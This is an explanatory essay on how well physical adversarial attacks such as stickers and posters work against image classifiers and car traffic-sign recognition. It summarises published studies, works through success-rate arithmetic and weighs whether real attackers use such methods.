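The inverse of the same ratio is the number of times the defender catches an attacker for each successful attack, which is 9.5 at r = 5% and d = 50%. Whether that deters anyone depends on the penalty. If the filter on a photo-sharing site closes a free account after a failed upload, the attacker can open another, so retrying takes little effort and even an attack that works 5% of the time is dangerous. The penalty is greater at a face-recognition gate where a guard stops everyone the gate rejects. A disguise that works 40% of the time would lead to arrest more often than entry, and someone who had to pass five such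 gates would get through all of them only about 1% of the time.

These figures are for an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely and whose tries each have the same, independent chance of success. With a limit of ten tries, the 84% falls to 39%. It also falls if some images never flip. If r is 10% for half the images and 0 for the rest, the average is still 5%, but at d = 1% the attacker eventually succeeds on 46% of all the images. As with the best-of-K rate, we have to apply the formula to each image and then average the results.

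### The defender's side

Even a low success rate can threaten an operator, because attempts from all attackers add up. Suppose a photo service receives 10 million images a day, one in 1,000 carries an attack, and 0.5% of the attacks work. About 50 attacks then succeed every day.

The other 9,950 attacks fail, and each failure gives the operator a chance to learn about the attack. If the operator's monitoring flags 1% of these failures, it produces about 100 useful alerts a day. But if it also flags one ordinary image in 1,000, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Checking them all takes staff, which is one reason a small d can be hard to raise.

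Large services don't rely on a single model. In a talk on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) described Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers should stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Because the verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, it is harder for a spammer to work out which change helped.

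Layers like these raise d and also reduce r. If a patch fools the last model 40% of the time, but only one try in ten reaches that model, the patch works on 4% of tries. A success rate measured on the last model alone would be ten times too high.

### Road signs in early tests

Road signs are a common test of whether attacks work outside a computer, because a moving car's camera captures the same sign from many distances and angles. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. They altered 100 of the photographs to make YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in pictures, miss the sign. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints.

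With one of the three attack methods, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. The researchers also altered 30 other signs to fool a sign classifier instead of YOLO, and one of these attacks became more effective as distance increased. YOLO found 7% of these altered signs from 1.5 metres and 30% of the unaltered ones, but with only 30 signs, that is about two compared with nine.

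Lu and colleagues also hadn't designed their attacks to work from several distances. They left open whether such attacks were possible, and wrote that if they weren't, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) soon showed that it was possible, at least against a classifier. The researchers optimised each attack over photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. They had full access to the classifier, which they had trained themselves to recognise 17 American signs. The aim was to make it read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit:

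| Attack on the stop sign | From 15 fixed positions | From a moving car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |

The fixed positions were between 5 and 40 feet away. The car travelled at up to 20 mph, and the researchers counted every tenth frame of the video. In both tests the classifier recognised the unaltered sign every time.

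Each 100% success rate in the first column comes from 15 photographs of one attacked sign. Even if we treat the photographs as independent, the Wilson interval is 80% to 100%, and it applies to viewing positions for that sign, not to stop signs in general. Some of the successes were also narrow. In the photograph taken from 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the classifier gave the art-covered sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign.

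The classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues replied that the best detectors of the time still recognised the stickered signs. Later in 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry of the same group, reported printed objects that fooled two detectors, though this required large changes to the image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

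### Commercial cars

A success on one car doesn't show how many other cars the attack would fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 with stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car. To make the stickers, they took the three published methods that had worked on more than one model in physical tests and ran each on two publicly available detectors.

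Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. Wang and colleagues drove past each attacked sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive.

| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
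| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 (the 2017 stickers) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The published success rates didn't predict even the order of the methods, since the one with the highest rate fooled none of the cars. Wang and colleagues had to recreate all three methods, but poor copies are an unlikely explanation, because their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

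Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives, and the other 28 failed on all three. The 90 drives therefore give little more information about the success rate across combinations than 30 would, and the 95% Wilson interval for 2 in 30 is 2% to 21%. For a single combination, three failures in three drives are compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%.

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, where two of the six stop-sign attacks worked. No attack worked on the other three cars, so 6.7% isn't the success rate for any of the four cars. An attacker with access to the vulnerable car who tried the six attacks in random order would need 2.3 tries on average to find one that works. Testing 14 signs on a car, with three drives per sign, took just over two hours. Once the signs are made, an attacker can therefore find one that works on this car quickly,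 but may never find one that works on the others.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate seems generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Three of the four cars stored each sign they detected. Wang and colleagues showed these cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The cars still displayed the sign.

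Because of this storage, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works at each independently with probability x, it hides a sign with probability x^m and creates a false one with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m, which is the best-of-K rate for m tries.

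With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. A paper that averages over video frames would report 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to frames from research detectors, with the attacker having full access. RP2's success rate at hiding stop signs fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The calculation assumes the moments are independent, which probably makes hiding look somewhat harder than it is.

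Storing signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that two of the attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter too.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested the easier task in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to design posters that look like street art or a logo but that a car detects as a road sign. They refined the designs on a public detector with a single graphics card and printed them at 60 centimetres. In outdoor video recorded with a separate camera, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for the false stop sign was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

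Ma and colleagues then drove two commercial cars past posters imitating a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign, ten times for each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of drives. They report only this combined rate, which implies at least 30 drives. They cleared each car's stored signs between drives so that a sign displayed on one drive couldn't carry over to the next.

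Here the rate on the cars was higher than the average over video frames, as we would expect if one detection is enough. By the same formula, the night-time rate of 47.8% would become 96% over five independent moments, but the cars weren't tested at night. We can't attribute the gap between 6.7% and 97% to the task alone, because the two studies also used different attacks and cars.

Both studies counted an attack as successful if the dashboard displayed the wrong thing, and neither measured whether the car would brake or fail to stop. Ma and colleagues did test this in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the car stop on all ten drives, while three older attacks never made it stop.

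Papers still commonly report success rates measured in the laboratory. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a rate close to 80% for stickers along the edges of traffic signs, but the attackers had full access to the classifier and the signs were printed on A4 paper. Given how the three earlier methods did on real cars, this rate is weak evidence that the stickers would fool cars on the road.

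### Do real attackers bother?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks that have been known for decades.

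Their other evidence comes from a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed fewer queries, but they may well have spent more working time on their attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found that academic papers never counted this human effort.

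Others have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known "real-world" attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects intruders in network traffic, since outsiders can't see the model's gradients and have no easy way to query it.

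This evidence has gaps. An incident database contains only the failures that people noticed and reported, and a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake. The 9,000 phishing pages were those the detector was uncertain about, so they would not include a page that it misclassified with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim. Attackers can also search without gradients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best one.

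In 2021 OpenAI called typographic attacks "far from simply an academic concern". The best evidence for this is that a handwritten label needs no gradients and hardly any search, so each success takes little more effort than writing another note. Where an attacker can retry freely, even the 36% success rate of "$$$" would be more than enough. A handwritten note is also a very simple tactic, which is compatible with what Apruzzese and colleagues say about attackers.

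But OpenAI tested CLIP itself, not a product that anyone relied on, and was still deciding whether to release the larger versions. Several newer models largely ignore an unrelated word on a sticky note. Anyone who looks at the object can also see the note, so d is higher wherever people are watching.

A third view is that any reliable failure matters, however rare, because searching keeps getting easier and someone will eventually find it. The best evidence for this view is the car that two of the stop-sign attacks fooled. The low average success rate of 6.7% doesn't reduce the risk to that car's owner, and if other cars of that model run the same software, the stickers should work on them too. Ma and colleagues made their posters without querying the cars they later fooled, and they report that their method takes less computing time than earlier ones.

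An easier search still doesn't remove the risk of using the attack. The value of r / (r + (1 − r)d) depends only on r and d, so an easier search helps only if the attacker finds an attack with a higher r or a lower d. More searching may not find one. In the malware study, trying more changes at each step helped at first, but the gains soon shrank. Wang and colleagues also reported the two successful attacks to the car's manufacturer, which can now try to fix the weakness.

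Attackers also have other options. Apruzzese and colleagues expect them to choose the easiest way to reach their goal. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, and someone who wants cars to stop can put up a real stop sign, which also stops human drivers. Ma and colleagues reply that their posters break no traffic rules and attract less suspicion than a false sign. Their survey of 121 people only partly supports this. Only 21% took the poster for a real sign, but only 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life.
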